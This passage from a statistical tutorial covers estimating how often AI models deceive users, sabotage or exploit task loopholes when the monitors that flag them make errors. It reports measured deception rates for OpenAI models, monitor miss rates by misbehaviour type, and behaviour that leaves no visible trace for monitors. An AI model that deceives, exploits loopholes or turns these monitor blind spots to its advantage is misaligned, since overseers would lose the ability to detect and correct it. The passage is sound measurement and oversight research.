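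A reader might try to narrow this by assuming that 81% of the flags on real traffic were also right. Prevalence would then be 0.021 × 0.81/0.84, or about 2.0%. But the right figure depends on the unstated share of deceptive conversations in OpenAI's internal dataset. If the monitor's error rates were the same on real traffic, that share determines the false-positive rate and so the prevalence for each model:

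| Deceptive share of the internal dataset | False-positive rate | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 2.3% | 5.5% | 3.2 |
| 2% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 5.3% | 3.2 |
| 5% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 4.5% | 3.3 |
| 9% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 3.5% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 19.7% | Impossible | Impossible | – |

The 50% row is impossible because it implies more false flags than the monitor raised in total. The same is true of any share above about 10%. The estimate of 2.0% is right only if about 2% of the dataset was deceptive. Developers often include many more positive examples than this in a validation set, because otherwise they would have too few to measure recall.

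If the monitor had the same error rates for both models, the gap in prevalence is 0.027/(0.84 − f). The false-positive rate, f, is between 0% and 2.1%, so the gap is between 3.2 and 3.3 percentage points. This range is much narrower than the range for either model's prevalence, which for o3 is 3.3% to 5.7%. The ratio is much less certain than the gap. Deception was at least 2.3 times as common in o3's responses, but the ratio has no upper limit because gpt-5-thinking's rate could be zero.

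Applying the same precision to both models would give rates of 2.0% for gpt-5-thinking and 4.6% for o3, a gap of only 2.6 percentage points. These rates would be right only if the monitor wrongly flagged about 1.0% of o3's honest responses but 0.4% of gpt-5-thinking's.

Both the upper bound of 2.5% and the narrow range for the gap depend on recall being 84% on real traffic. If recall was 60%, gpt-5-thinking's prevalence could be as high as 3.5% and the gap would be about 4.5 to 4.7 points. The gap would also be much less certain if the error rates differed between the models. They may have differed, because gpt-5-thinking had more flags than o3 in only one category, failing to cite sources when its instructions required them, and OpenAI says in the card that many of these cases had no relevant sources to cite. If some of those flags were false, the true gap is larger than calculated here.

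Readers can't add sampling error to these bounds because OpenAI doesn't give the number of conversations or the size of the validation dataset. In April 2026 it added a section to the card with true-negative rates (another name for specificity), but these come from different tests and don't provide the missing figure.

### Whether the bounds are too wide to act on

A range such as 0% to 2.5% is open to the objection that it doesn't help anyone decide what to do, though Manski and Molinari published far wider bounds. Their bounds on the share of people in Illinois who had been infected as of 6 April 2020 were 0.1% and 51.7%.

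Whether a range is too wide depends on the decision. If a developer had decided in advance not to release a model that deceives users in more than 5% of responses, bounds of 0% to 2.5% would be narrow enough. If the limit were 1%, the same bounds wouldn't show whether the model exceeded it. A single estimate of 2.0% would be above that limit, but it would depend on an assumption about the proportions in a dataset that the reader hasn't seen.

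The width also shows which measurement is missing. In the running example, the evaluator can recalculate the bounds as if one of the error rates were known exactly:

| What the evaluator knows | Lowest prevalence | Highest prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| A range for both error rates | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Sensitivity is exactly 90% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Specificity is exactly 99% | 2.1% | 2.5% |

Learning the exact specificity would remove about four fifths of the range's width, while knowing the sensitivity exactly would barely narrow it. For GPT-5, the missing measurement is the share of flags on real traffic that were correct. Suppose OpenAI had people read 200 randomly chosen flagged responses from gpt-5-thinking, and they confirmed 162. The exact 95% interval for precision would be about 75% to 86%. With a recall of 84%, prevalence would then be between 1.9% and 2.2%.

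Manski and Molinari also say that stronger assumptions would narrow their bounds, but that better data would be more satisfactory. They call for random testing and for studies of how often negative results are wrong. Sometimes researchers have to plan ahead to collect the missing data. Venkataramani, Manski and Mullahy (2025), in *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification*, study what happens when an organisation changes how it classifies people, so that old findings no longer match the new categories. They get wide bounds, and suggest using both classifications for a time. An evaluator who replaces a detector could do the same by running the old and new versions on the same outputs.

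Other researchers make stronger assumptions to get more precise results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses limits on a judge's error rates to make a single estimate vary less, especially when there are few human labels, but this introduces a small bias. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) builds assumed limits into a statistical test. Tighter limits make the test better at detecting real differences, but if the judge is worse than the limits allow, the test can give false positives more often than it should. Bounds on prevalence can also be wrong when the assumed range is too narrow. If the detector's real sensitivity on the tested model is 60%, a range whose lowest value is 82.4% can produce bounds that exclude the true prevalence.

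Asking more language models to judge the same outputs doesn't remove the need for human labels. Methods that estimate judges' error rates from how often the judges agree usually assume that they make mistakes independently. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that without this assumption, the judges' answers alone don't determine prevalence. The paper relies on outside validation to bound sensitivity and specificity.

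A second detector can narrow the bounds if its error rates also have validated limits. Suppose a stricter detector flags 150 of the same 10,000 outputs, with a sensitivity between 50% and 70% and a specificity of at least 99.8%. The corner rule gives a prevalence between 1.9% and 3.0%. Both detectors examined the same outputs, so the true prevalence must lie in both ranges, and the lower bound rises from 1.3% to 1.9%. If the ranges didn't overlap and sampling error couldn't explain the gap, at least one of the assumed limits must be wrong.

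*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends correcting the flag rate only when the validation data cover the agent under test and the judge can distinguish outputs that show the behaviour from those that don't. In all other cases, it recommends reporting a range of possible values.

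## Using prior information about the detector's errors

Bounds include every error rate in the assumed range but don't show which rates are likely. In the running example, the corner rule allows a specificity as low as 98.2%, but a detector that bad would wrongly flag about 18 of the 1,000 validation outputs on average, and this one flagged 10. A specificity near 99% fits that result much better. Bayesian methods use this information. The evaluator starts with a probability distribution for each unknown rate, called the prior, and updates it with the data to get the posterior distribution.

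### The Bayesian model

The usual prior for a rate is a Beta distribution, which covers the values from 0 to 1. Beta(1, 1) is uniform, meaning that all values are equally likely. An evaluator who starts from Beta(a, b) and observes s successes and t failures ends with Beta(a + s, b + t).

In the running example, the detector caught 90 of the 100 validation outputs with the behaviour and missed 10, so a uniform prior on sensitivity becomes Beta(91, 11). It left 990 of the other 1,000 unflagged and wrongly flagged 10, so a uniform prior on specificity becomes Beta(991, 11).

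The full model adds prevalence and the flags on the test outputs. With "~" meaning "follows the distribution", it is:

θ, Se and Sp ~ Beta(1, 1)

validation outputs correctly flagged ~ Binomial(m₁, Se)

validation outputs correctly left unflagged ~ Binomial(m₀, Sp)

test outputs flagged ~ Binomial(n, p), where p = Se·θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ)

A computer program weights every combination of the three rates by how well it predicts the observed counts. Adding up the weights for each value of θ gives the posterior for prevalence. In the running example, the posterior's median is 2.2% and its middle 95% runs from about 1.3% to 2.9%. This range is a 95% credible interval, so prevalence lies inside it with 95% probability if the model and the priors are right. The Lang–Reiczigel interval was 1.4% to 3.0%, so the two methods nearly agree with 1,100 validation labels and uniform priors.

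A credible interval can't extend below 0% or above 100%, so it avoids negative estimates, but the conflict between the validation and test data that causes them can remain. Suppose again that the detector had flagged only 20 of the 10,000 test outputs. To fit both this result and the validation set, the statistical model would raise its estimate of specificity from 99% to about 99.7% and put the prevalence close to zero. But a detector with that specificity would wrongly flag 10 or more of 1,000 outputs in fewer than one in a thousand validations. The interval doesn't show this conflict, so the evaluator has to check for it separately.

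### The Santa Clara antibody survey

The best-known dispute over this method concerns a survey from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues (2020) tested 3,330 residents recruited through Facebook advertisements, and 50 (1.5%) tested positive for antibodies. Weighting the sample to match the county by postcode, sex and race raised the rate to 2.8%. The team then corrected for the test's errors under three sets of error rates and got estimates from 2.5% to 4.2%. Across the three sets, the 95% intervals spanned 1.8% to 5.7%.

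These estimates implied that the number of people infected was 50 to 85 times the official case count, and that the virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of those infected. Earlier estimates of this death rate, from places with outbreaks, were 0.5% to 1%.

The evidence on false positives came from 401 blood samples without the antibodies, two of which the test had wrongly marked as positive. That is a specificity of 99.5%, but with a 95% confidence interval of 98.3% to 99.9%. At a specificity of 98.5%, testing 3,330 people with no infections would produce about 50 false positives. The statistician Andrew Gelman told The Stanford Daily that the true rate was obviously not zero, "but the data are consistent with zero."

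Bendavid and colleagues accounted for false positives. Gelman (2024), in *Stanford medical school professor misrepresents what I wrote*, stresses that he objected to how they handled the uncertainty in the false-positive rate. When they pooled all their validation data, they estimated a prevalence of 2.75%, with a margin of 0.74 percentage points. The uncertainty in specificity alone should have contributed a margin of about 0.84 points, according to the delta-method formula used earlier for the running example. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, conclude that the team applied that formula incorrectly.

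Gelman and Carpenter fitted the model above, with uniform priors, to the raw counts: 50 positives among 3,330 residents, 399 correct negatives out of 401, and 103 correct positives out of 122. Their 95% interval for prevalence runs from 0% to 1.8%. They report the shortest interval that holds 95% of the posterior instead of the middle 95%. The middle 95% always cuts off the lowest 2.5% of the distribution, so it can't include zero even when zero is among the most plausible values. Their results differ from the published figures partly because they leave out the weighting, which had nearly doubled the rate.

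By the time of this analysis, Bendavid and colleagues had already revised their paper, using 13 studies of the test's specificity and three of its sensitivity. They pooled the studies as if the test performed identically in every laboratory. Before weighting, this gave an interval of 0.7% to 1.8%, according to Gelman (2020), in *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study*. The specificity studies differed from each other by more than chance would explain, so Gelman and Carpenter let both error rates vary between laboratories. They assumed that each laboratory's rate comes from a bell curve on the log-odds scale, and put a prior on the width of that curve. The result depends heavily on this prior:

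| Assumed variation between laboratories | 95% interval for prevalence |
|---|---|
| None (Bendavid and colleagues) | 0.7% to 1.8% |
| Possibly large (weak prior) | 0% to 16% |
| Probably small (stronger prior) | 0.1% to 2.1% |

Only 1.5% of the sample tested positive, so prevalence could be 16% only if the test caught about one infection in eleven. Three studies are too few to show how much sensitivity varies, so the weak prior allowed a sensitivity as low as 6.5%. Gelman and Carpenter didn't believe sensitivity was that low, so they chose a prior under which a new laboratory's sensitivity would probably be between 78% and 87%. The median estimate of prevalence was 1.6% under both priors.

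Gelman and Carpenter changed the prior after seeing a result they found implausible. They defend this as adding knowledge they had left out, and few people would argue for a sensitivity of 6.5%. But an evaluator with an interest in the result could change the prior in the same way to get the answer they want. It is safer to choose the priors before counting the flags or, as Gelman and Carpenter did, to publish the result under each prior.

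They conclude that the survey's data fit the original claims but also fit an infection rate near zero. The rate couldn't have been exactly zero, because the county had already confirmed 956 cases, or about 0.05% of its population. A uniform prior on prevalence doesn't use that fact.

### Modelling the grader and the result together

*Skewed Score* applies Bayesian methods to automated graders of AI outputs. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, propose one regression that estimates how well a model performs and how its graders differ from people. In the simplest version, people and an automated grader both score answers from two models, A and B, from 1 to 10. The regression predicts each score from a hidden quantity:

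φ = β₀ + β₁·(grader) + β₂·(model)

Here "grader" is +1 for the automated grader and −1 for the human, and "model" is +1 for A and −1 for B. The difference between the graders is 2β₁ and the difference between the models is 2β₂. Estimated cut-off points convert φ into a score. The priors on the effects are normal distributions centred on zero, so the expected bias before seeing any data is zero.

Adding a term for each pairing of grader and model can reveal a grader that favours one model. In the paper's example, two automated graders each appeared to favour answers from its own model family, but the credible intervals partly overlapped, so the evidence was weak. Evaluators with many graders can treat each one as a draw from a group of human or automated graders, which gives steadier estimates for those that scored few answers.

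The framework can also separate a constant difference in strictness from random disagreement. In another example, the standard measure of agreement between graders was below zero, but agreement was much higher after Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average strictness from the predictions. Developers could therefore fix most of the disagreement by recalibrating the graders. All the examples use simulated data, so they show how to use the method but don't show how biased real graders are.

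To estimate prevalence with a detector that gives only yes or no, an evaluator needs a model with separate terms for sensitivity and specificity. The average difference between graders is the wrong measure because it depends on how common the behaviour is. In the running example's validation set, the misses and false flags cancel out, so the estimated grader effect would be about zero. They wouldn't cancel on the test outputs, where the behaviour is rarer.

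Dubois and colleagues also suggest treating graders as equivalent when the estimated effect is close enough to zero, for example within 0.18 on the log-odds scale. That tolerance can be too loose for rare behaviours, since a shift of 0.18 raises a rate of 3.0% to 3.6%.

### Limiting the error rates

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* uses prior distributions only to set limits on a judge's error rates. People label a small random sample of the tested model's outputs, and the judge labels that sample and a much larger one. The method, constrained maximum likelihood, then has two steps:

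1. Start from uniform priors and use the human labels to calculate a 75% credible interval for the judge's true-positive rate and another for its false-positive rate.
2. Find the prevalence and error rates that make all the labels most probable, while keeping both error rates inside their intervals.

The running example's validation counts would give limits of about 86% to 93% for sensitivity and 0.7% to 1.5% for the false-positive rate. (The validation set there isn't a random sample of the test outputs, so the method as published wouldn't apply to it.)

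Limits set from a 75% interval will exclude the true rate about one time in four. The paper argues that the resulting bias is acceptable because the limits also reduce the estimate's variance when there are few human labels. It proves results about this trade-off for a simplified version, where the evaluator fixes both error rates at single values. The bias from wrong values stays the same as the amount of data grows, while the benefit from lower variance shrinks, so with enough data the unconstrained method becomes more accurate. As with the Rogan–Gladen estimate, errors in the false-positive rate matter most when a behaviour is rare. At a prevalence of 2.25%, they cause about 43 times as much bias as equal errors in sensitivity.

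In tests on toxic comments and on unsafe answers from a chatbot, the mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with other methods such as PPI++. Grouping the outputs helped more than the limits did. A version that groups them by the judge's confidence, and estimates the error rates separately in each group, reduced the mean squared error by up to about 23% on the comments and 30% on the unsafe answers. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. Because mean squared error is in squared units, a 9% reduction makes the typical error only about 5% smaller, and a 30% reduction makes it about 16% smaller.

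### When the prior decides the answer

Priors matter most when there are few labels, which is also when evaluators most want to use them. Suppose the running example's validation set had contained only 50 outputs without the behaviour, and the detector had flagged none of them. To isolate the effect of specificity, take the flag rate as exactly 3% and sensitivity as exactly 90%. Three evaluators have these data, and all use a uniform prior on prevalence. The first also uses a uniform prior on specificity. The second adds results from an earlier detector that made no false flags on 500 outputs, and the third adds results from one that made 10 false flags on 500 outputs.

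| Prior on specificity | Median prevalence | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.3% | 0.2% to 3.3% |
| As if from 0 false flags in 500 | 3.2% | 2.6% to 3.3% |
| As if from 10 false flags in 500 | 1.3% | 0.2% to 2.3% |

The last two intervals don't overlap, although the evaluators saw the same flags and the same validation results. Only more labels, or better evidence about whether the earlier detector resembles this one, would help settle the disagreement. Testing more outputs wouldn't help, because the calculation already treats the flag rate as exact.

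The uniform prior also assumes that a detector's false-positive rate is as likely to be above 50% as below it. Hardly anyone would believe this of a detector in use, so the prior is not neutral.

This dependence is the main argument for bounds. An evaluator can't tell from the flags alone whether a behaviour is common and often missed, or rarer with many false flags. If validation data don't settle this either, the prior determines the shape of the posterior, and a reader may mistake the posterior's peak for a finding. Manski and Molinari's objection to estimates that rest on poorly justified assumptions applies to such a prior too, whereas with bounds the evaluator has to defend only the limits.

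Bayesians reply that bounds don't distinguish extreme values from likely ones. The corner-rule range of 0.6% to 3.8% for the running example allows for all three rates being wrong at once. The credible interval is narrower, at 1.3% to 2.9%, because that combination has a very low probability under the prior. Choosing bounds also takes judgement, since an evaluator who assumes that sensitivity is at least 82.4% treats 82.3% as impossible. Gelman and Carpenter add that every reasonable analysis of the Santa Clara data needed outside information about the test, and that pooling the studies amounted to a very strong prior that laboratories don't differ at all.

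Both arguments are sound, and the choice between them depends on where the prior comes from. The credible interval is the better report if the prior summarises labelled outputs from the same detector on similar material, because ignoring the prior would discard evidence. If the prior is an opinion about a detector that nobody has tested on such material, it is more honest to report bounds.

### Reporting how much the prior matters

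Readers can judge a prior more easily if the evaluator expresses it as a number of labels. "Beta(501, 1)" means little to most people, but "as if we had already seen 500 outputs without the behaviour and no false flags" lets them ask whether anyone has such evidence. The evaluator can then repeat the analysis with a uniform prior and with the most favourable and least favourable priors that an informed critic might hold. For the running example with its full validation set, the same three priors as before give:

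| Prior on specificity | Median prevalence | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.2% | 1.3% to 2.9% |
| As if from 0 false flags in 500 | 2.6% | 1.9% to 3.2% |
| As if from 10 false flags in 500 | 1.9% | 1.0% to 2.6% |

The intervals now overlap, because 1,000 real labels outweigh 500 imaginary ones. Whichever prior the reader prefers, the evaluator can say that prevalence is probably below 3.5%, but not whether it is above 2%.

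When more than one prior is uncertain, a chart is clearer than a table. Gelman and Carpenter plotted the median and interval for prevalence against the width of each prior. The median barely moved, but the upper end of the interval rose steeply once the prior allowed sensitivity to vary a lot between laboratories. The prior on variation in specificity mattered much less because they had 13 studies of specificity, so another sensitivity study would have been more useful than another specificity study.

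The prior on prevalence needs the same check. In the running example, this prior has little effect. Replacing the uniform prior with Beta(1, 99), which has a mean of 1%, lowers the estimate from about 2.2% to 2.0%.

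## Whether measured error rates carry over to the model being tested

Corrected estimates, priors built from validation counts, and bounds whose limits come from validation all take the detector's sensitivity and specificity from a validation set. They assume that the detector makes errors at the same rates on the model under test as on the validation set. The ways of reporting a result differ mainly in how much they rely on this assumption.

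Lee and colleagues state the assumption as an equation:

Pr(flagged | behaviour present or absent) in the test set = Pr(flagged | behaviour present or absent) in the validation set

Lee and colleagues assume that the detector's false positive and false negative rates don't depend on which model wrote the outputs or for which task. They defend this by pointing out that evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt on the outputs used to measure the error rates and on those from the model being tested. That keeps the detector fixed, but its error rates also depend on the outputs it reads.

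### When only prevalence changes

Under this assumption, prevalence can differ between the two sets. The Rogan–Gladen estimate remains valid because it uses only sensitivity and specificity from the validation set, and neither depends on how common the behaviour is.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) adds the average gap between the human labels and the flags, and that gap does depend on the mix. If prevalence is θ_v in the labelled sample and θ in the test set, the expected gap in the sample is

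(1 − J)θ_v − (1 − Sp)

Adding it to the test set's flag rate, (1 − Sp) + J·θ, gives

PPI estimate = θ + (1 − J)(θ_v − θ)

The estimate is right if the two prevalences are equal. In the running example they are 9.1% and 2.25%, and 1 − J is 0.11, so the error is about 0.75 percentage points, which is why PPI returns the uncorrected 3.0%.

Lee and colleagues simulated this kind of change by holding the true share of correct answers at 50% in the test set and varying it from 25% to 75% in the validation set. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, but PPI was biased. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the values in their other simulations, the formula gives PPI a bias of up to 10 percentage points in either direction.

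*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found the same weakness in its own method, which uses human labels to recalibrate a judge's numerical scores. The estimates were 14 points too low when 30% of the validation labels were positive, and 14 points too high when 70% were. The Rogan–Gladen estimate's average bias stayed below 0.7 points. The paper calls this an advantage of Rogan–Gladen, although its own method used human labels much more efficiently.

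Lee and colleagues gave the simulated judge in their test the same error rates in both sets. The result shows that the correction works when the error rates match, but the simulation can't show whether a real detector's error rates would stay the same on a new model.

### How a new model changes the error rates

Sensitivity is an average over easy and hard cases. Suppose the detector in the running example catches 95% of blatant cases and 45% of subtle ones, and that 90 of the 100 validation cases were blatant. Its sensitivity in validation is then 90%. If half of a new model's cases are subtle, sensitivity falls to 70%, even though the detector still catches the same share of each kind. A flag rate of 3.0% would then correspond to a prevalence of 2.9%, but the error rates from validation would give an estimate of 2.25%.

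Specificity can change in the same way. A model that often considers cheating and then decides against it produces more transcripts that are honest but look suspicious.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the length or style of an answer, or the type of prompt, can break the assumption. They suggest measuring the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting within each group and then combining the results. This works for features an evaluator can see in every output, but not for subtlety, because nobody knows which unflagged outputs contain subtle cases. Splitting the validation labels among groups also makes each error rate less certain. A similar problem affects judges that report a confidence score. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier studies of those scores didn't test whether a recalibration fitted on one task works on another.

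### Fiedler's study of shared error rates

To reduce labelling, evaluators measure a judge's error rates on one model and reuse them for the next model. James Fiedler tests this practice in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The judges in the paper grade answers as correct or incorrect, so sensitivity is the share of correct answers that a judge accepts, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects.

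Fiedler first simulated two models whose true accuracy differed by 5 percentage points. In one series, J was 0.05 higher for the second model, and Fiedler varied the judge's overall quality. The 95% intervals from the shared correction contained the true difference too rarely even at moderate values of J, and even less often as J fell, because dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch. In the other series, J was 0.3 for the first model and up to 0.6 for the second. At the largest gap, the shared correction was more biased than the uncorrected scores, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. In both series, the intervals from PPI++ with labels from each model contained the true difference close to 95% of the time.

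The study then used real answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with known answers. A judge read each model's reasoning, with the letter of the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the right choice. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for validation and the rest as the test set. The shared correction used error rates measured only on Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were an established model with existing labels and Gemma a new one without any.

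In biology, with Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The 95% interval for Gemma's J ran from −0.06 to 0.25, so the judge may have been no better than chance on Gemma's answers. Most of the difference between the models came from sensitivity, as the judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Specificity was low for both models, at 40% for Qwen and 35% for Gemma, though Fiedler emphasizes Gemma's low specificity in the discussion.

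Gemma was in fact the more accurate model, with 76.6% of its answers correct against Qwen's 71.8%. These are the estimates of its lead:

| Method | Gemma's lead (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | 4.8 | – |
| Uncorrected scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
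| PPI++, each model's own labels | 14.2 | 9.0 to 19.5 |

The shared correction could not have fixed the direction, because when two models share error rates, it only divides the uncorrected difference by J, which is positive here. Dividing −12.7 by 0.38 gives about −33. The judge had ranked the models in the wrong order by rejecting a quarter of Gemma's correct answers, and the correction made the wrong result larger while its interval still excluded zero. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same reversal, with an estimate of −21.8 points using shared error rates. Using separate error rates for each model avoided a confident mistake, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but estimated the lead at about three times its true size.

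Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model, and the difference between the two values, before sharing error rates. In biology, the interval for the difference excluded zero, which would have been a clear warning. In mathematics, with Mistral Large, J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, but the interval for the difference just included zero, so the check would not have given a clear warning. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval of 3.0 to 15.6, when it was really 0.3 points ahead. Fiedler therefore treats a large difference in J as a warning, but doesn't treat a small one as proof that sharing is safe.

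This check also missed a problem on the engineering questions. Mistral Large rejected 80% of Qwen's wrong answers but 64% of Gemma's, and it accepted slightly more of Gemma's correct answers. The two differences partly offset each other in J, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction gave Gemma a lead of 20.8 points, compared with a true lead of 1.2. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately across models.

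These judges were weak, and they scored only two small models on a single benchmark. Their J was never above 0.67, compared with 0.89 in the running example, so errors as large as those in biology are unlikely with a good detector. But when a behaviour is rare, a much smaller mismatch can reverse a comparison.

### A reversal in the running example

Fiedler also gives a formula for the error that borrowed rates cause. Let ΔSe and ΔSp be the new model's sensitivity and specificity minus the borrowed ones, and let J be the borrowed value. In large samples the error in the estimate is

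[θ·ΔSe − (1 − θ)·ΔSp]/J

At low prevalence, the specificity term dominates.

Suppose the detector flags 350 of 10,000 outputs from a second model, a flag rate of 3.5%. With the original error rates, its prevalence is

(0.035 − 0.01)/0.89 = 2.8%

This is a rise from the first model's 2.25%. But suppose the detector's specificity on the second model is 98% instead of 99%, and its sensitivity is still 90%. Then J is 0.88 and prevalence is

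(0.035 − 0.02)/0.88 = 1.7%

The behaviour is less common in the second model. The detector still correctly classifies 98% of that model's innocent outputs, so few people would notice the change in its error rate by reading a sample. A false-positive rate of 1.5% would be enough to make the two models' measured rates equal.

The evaluator would still be misled after allowing for sampling error in the flags. The 95% interval for the apparent rise runs from about 0.01 to 1.1 points, which just excludes zero. With 100,000 outputs from each model and the same flag rates, the interval would still be wrong but would look much more convincing, running from about 0.4 to 0.7 points.

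Checking specificity directly takes many labels. The evaluator would need about 2,300 outputs from each model that don't show the behaviour to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 1% and 2%.

### Measured errors of detectors in use

In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI shows how much the sensitivity of its coding-agent monitor depends on the cases. In the last three rows below, the monitor had to rate the severity at 3 or higher, on its scale of 0 to 4, to count as catching a case:

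| Transcripts | Share caught |
|---|---|
| OAI-repo-sabotage, a benchmark | 100% |
| BashArena, a benchmark | 99.1% |
| 21 real internal transcripts that OpenAI labelled severity 3 | 97.6% |
| 63 transcripts that OpenAI labelled borderline severity 3 | 69% |
| Severity-3 cases, with their category removed from the monitor's prompt | Under 50% |

To correct this monitor's flag rate on a new model, an evaluator has to decide which row the new model's misbehaviour most resembles. Sensitivity is about 76% if all 84 labelled transcripts count as severe, but it could be below 50% if the new model misbehaves in ways that the prompt doesn't describe.

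The 97.6% is also uncertain because it comes from only 21 transcripts. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each, which averages out the monitor's randomness but adds no new cases. Even if a monitor caught all 21 every time, the exact 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from 84% to 100%. OpenAI reports no specificity with these figures, so readers couldn't calculate a corrected estimate even if they accepted the sensitivity.

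Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI describes how a new model raised a monitor's false-positive rate. The monitor reads a model's reasoning and decides, among other things, whether the model used a particular piece of evidence to answer a health question. GPT-5.5 sometimes considered the answer the evidence supported and then chose a different one, and the monitor tended to mistake the rejected answer for the final one. OpenAI told the monitor to work out the final answer first, but this helped only a little. The affected cases were rare, and the overall score on this test remained at 96%. An error of this size hardly matters when the behaviour is common, but in the running example, one extra false flag per 100 innocent outputs can reverse a comparison of rare behaviours.

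OpenAI suspects that some of its flags for fabricated facts are false positives, which would be the same kind of error. GPT-5.5 had a higher flag rate than GPT-5.4 in that category, but this is weak evidence that it invents facts more often until OpenAI measures the false positives on both models.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, measured both kinds of error for 22 language-model monitors. Their test contains 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, each paired with a harmless response to the same task. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. A single monitor's errors also varied widely by type of misbehaviour. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3 when it gave only a yes-or-no verdict:

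| Type of misbehaviour | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking safety rules or permissions | 1% | 47% | 0.52 |
| Adopting a wrong answer suggested in the prompt | 33% | 21% | 0.46 |
| Exploiting loopholes in the task | 10% | 65% | 0.25 |

Changing the detector's prompt also changed its error rates. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to quote evidence for its verdicts, its overall miss rate fell from 36% to 25%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 32% to 50%. Anyone who changes a detector's prompt therefore needs to measure its error rates again.

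Training a monitor on known cases can make its validation results especially misleading. The team trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to recognise insecure code. Its miss rate on new examples of insecure code fell from 59% to 0%, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. An evaluator who validated this monitor only on insecure code would have reported 100% sensitivity, but it missed 86% of the coding examples in which a model exploited a loophole.

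The benchmark's own error rates wouldn't carry over to ordinary outputs. Across all categories, DeepSeek-V3 had a miss rate of 17% and a false-alarm rate of 41%. If it flagged 3% of a new model's outputs, the Rogan–Gladen estimate would be about −90%, which is impossible. The harmless examples are probably harder than usual, because many come from prompts designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. The team also chose mostly inexpensive monitors, so stronger ones may make fewer errors. The variation between categories is better evidence than the rates, because the monitor and prompt were the same in every category.

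### Errors in the trusted labels

Validation measures how well a detector agrees with the labels, but the labels can be wrong. The fact-checker that OpenAI used for GPT-5 disagreed with human reviewers on 25% of claims, and OpenAI thought it caught more real errors than the reviewers did. Suppose it was right in 80% of the disagreements. Out of every 100 claims, the fact-checker would be wrong on 5 and the reviewers on 20, leaving aside claims that both got wrong. If the reviewers' labels were treated as correct, the fact-checker would appear to make 25 errors. An evaluator who used those labels to correct the fact-checker's results would add the reviewers' mistakes to the results.

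An agreement rate also can't replace sensitivity and specificity. If reviewers judge 10% of claims to be false, a fact-checker that approves every claim matches their verdicts 90% of the time. OpenAI's re-check of the disagreements was useful, but the people who settle them should not know which verdict came from the detector. They should also check some of the agreements, since a detector and a reviewer can make the same mistake.

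Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the truth as what human reviewers decide after resolving any disagreements. The corrected result then estimates how often people would say that an output shows the behaviour. This is reasonable to measure, as long as the report describes it that way.

Comparisons between models can still mislead, because reviewers' error rates may not carry over either. Suppose two models both cheat in 2.5% of outputs, and reviewers recognise 90% of the first model's cheats but only 60% of the second's. Even a correction that reproduced the reviewers' labels perfectly would give 2.25% for the first model and 1.5% for the second. New labels for the second model wouldn't reveal the mistake if the same reviewers supplied them.

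### Behaviour that leaves no trace

Some behaviour can't be seen in any single output. One of OpenAI's health tests for GPT-5.5 concerns whether a patient's own diagnosis influenced the model's answer. In the cases that the monitor missed, the model discussed the diagnosis cautiously, often raised the possibility that it was a trap, and didn't visibly cite it as evidence. The monitor concluded that the model hadn't used the diagnosis, which OpenAI considers reasonable. Yet across many answers, the model was more likely to choose the patient's diagnosis. A person reading the same transcripts would probably have made the same mistake.

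If reviewers can't see a case, they label it as innocent, so it never counts as a miss in validation. The measured sensitivity then covers only the visible cases. If half of all cases in the running example are invisible to reviewers, and the detector flags them no more often than innocent outputs, the corrected estimate is still 2.25%, although the true prevalence is 4.5%. More labels of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

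Evaluators can use experiments to label cases that they can't label by reading the outputs. For their examples of models adopting a suggested answer, Yang and colleagues asked each question with and without a misleading suggestion. They kept a case only if the same model answered correctly without the suggestion and switched to the wrong answer with it. Evaluators can also estimate a rate without labelling individual outputs. If a model chooses a diagnosis in 20% of runs when the patient doesn't mention it and in 30% when the patient does, the patient's opinion changed the answer in at least 10% of runs, apart from sampling error. This method only works for influences that the evaluator can add or remove, and it gives the rate in the experiment, which may differ from the rate in ordinary use.

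### Relabelling, widening the range or limiting the claim

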